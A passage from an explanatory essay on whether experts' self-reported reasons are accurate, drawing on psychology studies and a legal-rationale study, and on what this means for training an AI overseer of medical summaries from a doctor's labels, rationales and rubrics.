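| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The observers had seen all of the original person's choices and could apply the same general beliefs about homes or films. Since the observers did worse, the original people probably weren't relying only on the guesswork Nisbett and Wilson describe. They may have had direct access to their reasoning, or they may have known other things about themselves, such as how they had chosen homes in the past. Morris and colleagues favour direct access but don't claim to have ruled out the alternative.

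These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

However, people varied widely around this average. Some reported their weights almost perfectly, and others did worse than chance. Neither questionnaires about how reflective people considered themselves nor a test of reasoning ability predicted who would be accurate. A hospital therefore couldn't pick good informants by asking doctors how well they understand their own judgement.

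The task was also much easier than reviewing a medical summary. The table listed the nine things that could matter, whereas a doctor has to notice that a dose is missing from the record. The choices were everyday and low-stakes. The researchers had also told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, a condition Nisbett and Wilson had not tested.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Position influenced people who judged stockings, but no one thought it ought to matter. Morris and colleagues asked only about the attributes in the table and shuffled the order of the options. Their participants could have accurately reported how much kitchen quality affected their choices without knowing that they tended to pick the home on the right. If the same is true of doctors, the hospital can put some trust in what the doctor says about doses and allergies, but it should run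 its own tests for the effects of position and layout.

### When stated and fitted weights disagree

Psychologists fitted formulas to experts' judgements, the method behind the lens model, and also asked the experts how much weight they gave each cue. The stated weights often matched the fitted ones only moderately, which many took as evidence that experts lack insight into their own judgement.

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such a comparison involves two attempts to recover the expert's policy, one statistical and one based on the expert's own description. A fault in either attempt can cause a mismatch, even if the expert understands her own judgement perfectly.

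The fitted weights can be wrong when the cases can't separate two cues, as in the support-and-length example. The doctor might truthfully say that only support matters to her, and a researcher who fitted equal weights would wrongly conclude that length influences her without her knowledge. The weights can also be wrong if she objects to an unsupported dose only when the drug is dangerous. A weighted sum can't express that condition, so its weights would differ from any accurate description she gave.

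An ambiguous question can also make an expert's stated reasons seem wrong. Suppose a researcher asks how important allergies are, and the doctor says "extremely". If only two of the 200 summaries she judged left out an allergy, those omissions explain very little of the variation in her scores. She meant that leaving out an allergy is serious, but the formula measured how often it affected her scores.

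Morris and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by simulating people with known weights and checking that their method recovered those weights. They found that this required many choices, so they had each participant make 100.

An idea associated with Reilly and Doherty's 1989 and 1992 papers is that people can recognise their own policy more easily than they can describe it. This would fit the experience with Disciple, whose users could pick out the facts behind a decision but couldn't write them in formal language. Morris and colleagues also gave participants a lot of help by listing the attributes and describing each shortcut before asking whether they had used it. The participants first described their choices in their own words, but the researchers didn't analyse those descriptions in the paper, so the study can't show how much the help improved accuracy.

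### What counts as a sufficient reason

Even experts who report their reasons accurately may disagree about what those reasons justify. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four legal experts first had to agree on how to judge whether a passage from the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case supports a finding that a state violated someone's rights. They labelled three decisions separately, discussed their disagreements and revised their guidelines. They then repeated this with nine more decisions, in three rounds, before settling on a final version.

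The experts then judged passages that two computer methods had selected. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about whether individual passages supported the outcome was 0.73 for one method's passages and 0.53 for the other's. Many of the passages were broken fragments, so the experts might agree more about reasons written by a lawyer.

Their guidelines distinguish between a reason that supports a conclusion and a set of reasons that is sufficient for it. Only one expert judged sufficiency in the main study, so the study doesn't measure how much experts disagree about it. The distinction matters for overseers because two doctors might agree that an unsupported dose counts against a summary but disagree about whether it is enough to reject one. If both write "unsupported dose" as their rationale, their answers won't show this disagreement. A hospital could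 reveal it by asking each doctor whether she would still have rejected the summary if the unsupported dose had been its only fault.

The disagreement in the paper's title is between the experts and the computer methods, which selected the passages that most influenced a program's prediction of the outcome. One method was good at finding passages the program relied on, according to the researchers' automatic measures. But for seven of the ten cases, a legal expert found the passages it selected neither supportive nor sufficient. The program could predict violations fairly well using text that a lawyer wouldn't accept as a reason. An accurate account of the reasons an overseer actually used might be equally unconvincing to a doctor.

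### What each kind of teaching takes on trust

The forms of teaching differ in how much they depend on the doctor's knowledge of her own mind.

| Kind of teaching | What the hospital can observe | What depends on her own account |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Which summary she chose | Nothing |
| Demonstration | Which documents she opened and what she searched for | Her comments on why |
| Correction | What she changed | Her reason for the change |
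| Rationale | Which case and verdict she was explaining | The whole explanation |
| Rubric | The criteria she wrote | Whether she applies them, and with what weights |

Preference labels don't require experts to explain their choices, but they can still reflect influences the experts don't notice. If a doctor comparing two summaries tends to choose the one on the right, her labels will include that tendency. Showing the summaries in random order stops an overseer trained on her labels from mistaking position for quality, though her tendency still adds noise to the labels.

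The hospital can check the doctor's explanation of a correction against the edit she made. If she says she objected to a dose but changed only the layout, either the edit or the explanation is wrong. For a demonstration, the hospital can use a log of the documents she opened to see whether she checked the nursing notes.

A rationale has no such check built in, but the hospital could add one by using observers, as Morris and colleagues did. A second doctor would see the first doctor's cases and verdicts and write down what she thinks the reasons were. The hospital would then train one overseer on the first doctor's rationales and another on the second doctor's guesses, and test which better predicts the first doctor's verdicts on new summaries. If the guesses work equally well, the first doctor's rationales probably contain little that an informed colleague couldn't have supplied. A language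 model could also act as the observer, which would show whether collecting rationales was worth the doctors' time.

This test matters for measures such as rationale consistency, which reward an overseer for matching the reasons people wrote. If those reasons are mostly plausible guesses, a language model may be able to match them by guessing plausibly too.

Writing a rubric is harder than writing a rationale, because the doctor has to predict how she will judge summaries she hasn't seen. The participants in Morris and colleagues' studies described their weights only after making 100 choices.

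### Better ways to ask

Wu suggests asking people for their criteria before they commit to a choice, but doesn't test the idea. Asking first would stop the doctor from inventing criteria to fit a verdict she had already given, but she might write down respectable criteria and then ignore them. The codebook study found that having experts explain contested cases worked better than asking them general questions, but it didn't test whether their explanations were true.

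Minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect, test a reason without relying on the doctor's account of it. Nisbett and Wilson used the same principle when they removed the description of the crib for some readers. They compared different groups of people because someone who has read the description can't judge the passage as if they hadn't. Similarly, if the doctor has just said that the dose made her reject summary A, she may accept the corrected version partly to be consistent. To avoid this, the hospital could mix the edited summary into her work some weeks later, or show the two versions to different doctors. The second option reveals what influences doctors on average but gives less evidence about any one of them.

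Choosing from a list of possible reasons is quicker for the doctor than writing her own, and the list may remind her of a reason she would have left out. But a list of plausible reasons encourages the error that Nisbett and Wilson describe, because she can pick the one that sounds most like good medicine. Adding less flattering options, such as "the layout annoyed me", might help a little. Asking her to pick out, from several sets of past verdicts, the one that follows her own pattern would test whether she recognises her policy without having to describe it.

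The simplest change is to tell the doctor beforehand to notice how she decides, as Morris and colleagues did. They had no comparison group without this instruction, so its effect is unknown, but it takes almost no effort to give. The instruction might also make her judge more carefully than usual, in which case her reasons would be accurate only for the cases she reviewed that way.

### When the stated reason is the better standard

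Teaching an overseer the doctor's account of her reasons can be useful even when that account is false. Suppose an irritating layout makes her reject summaries more often, although she believes she ignores layout and thinks everyone should. An overseer trained on her labels would learn to penalise the layout, while one trained on her rubric might not. The hospital would probably prefer the overseer trained on her rubric, even though it would be worse at predicting her verdicts.

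Her verdicts can also be better than her stated rule. Her rubric might require a source for every statement, while she sensibly accepts a diagnosis that can be inferred from the patient's drugs. Testing both overseers against her verdicts would favour the one trained on her labels, whichever is better. The hospital would learn more by showing her the summaries on which the two overseers disagree, pointing out the difference, and asking which verdict she stands by.
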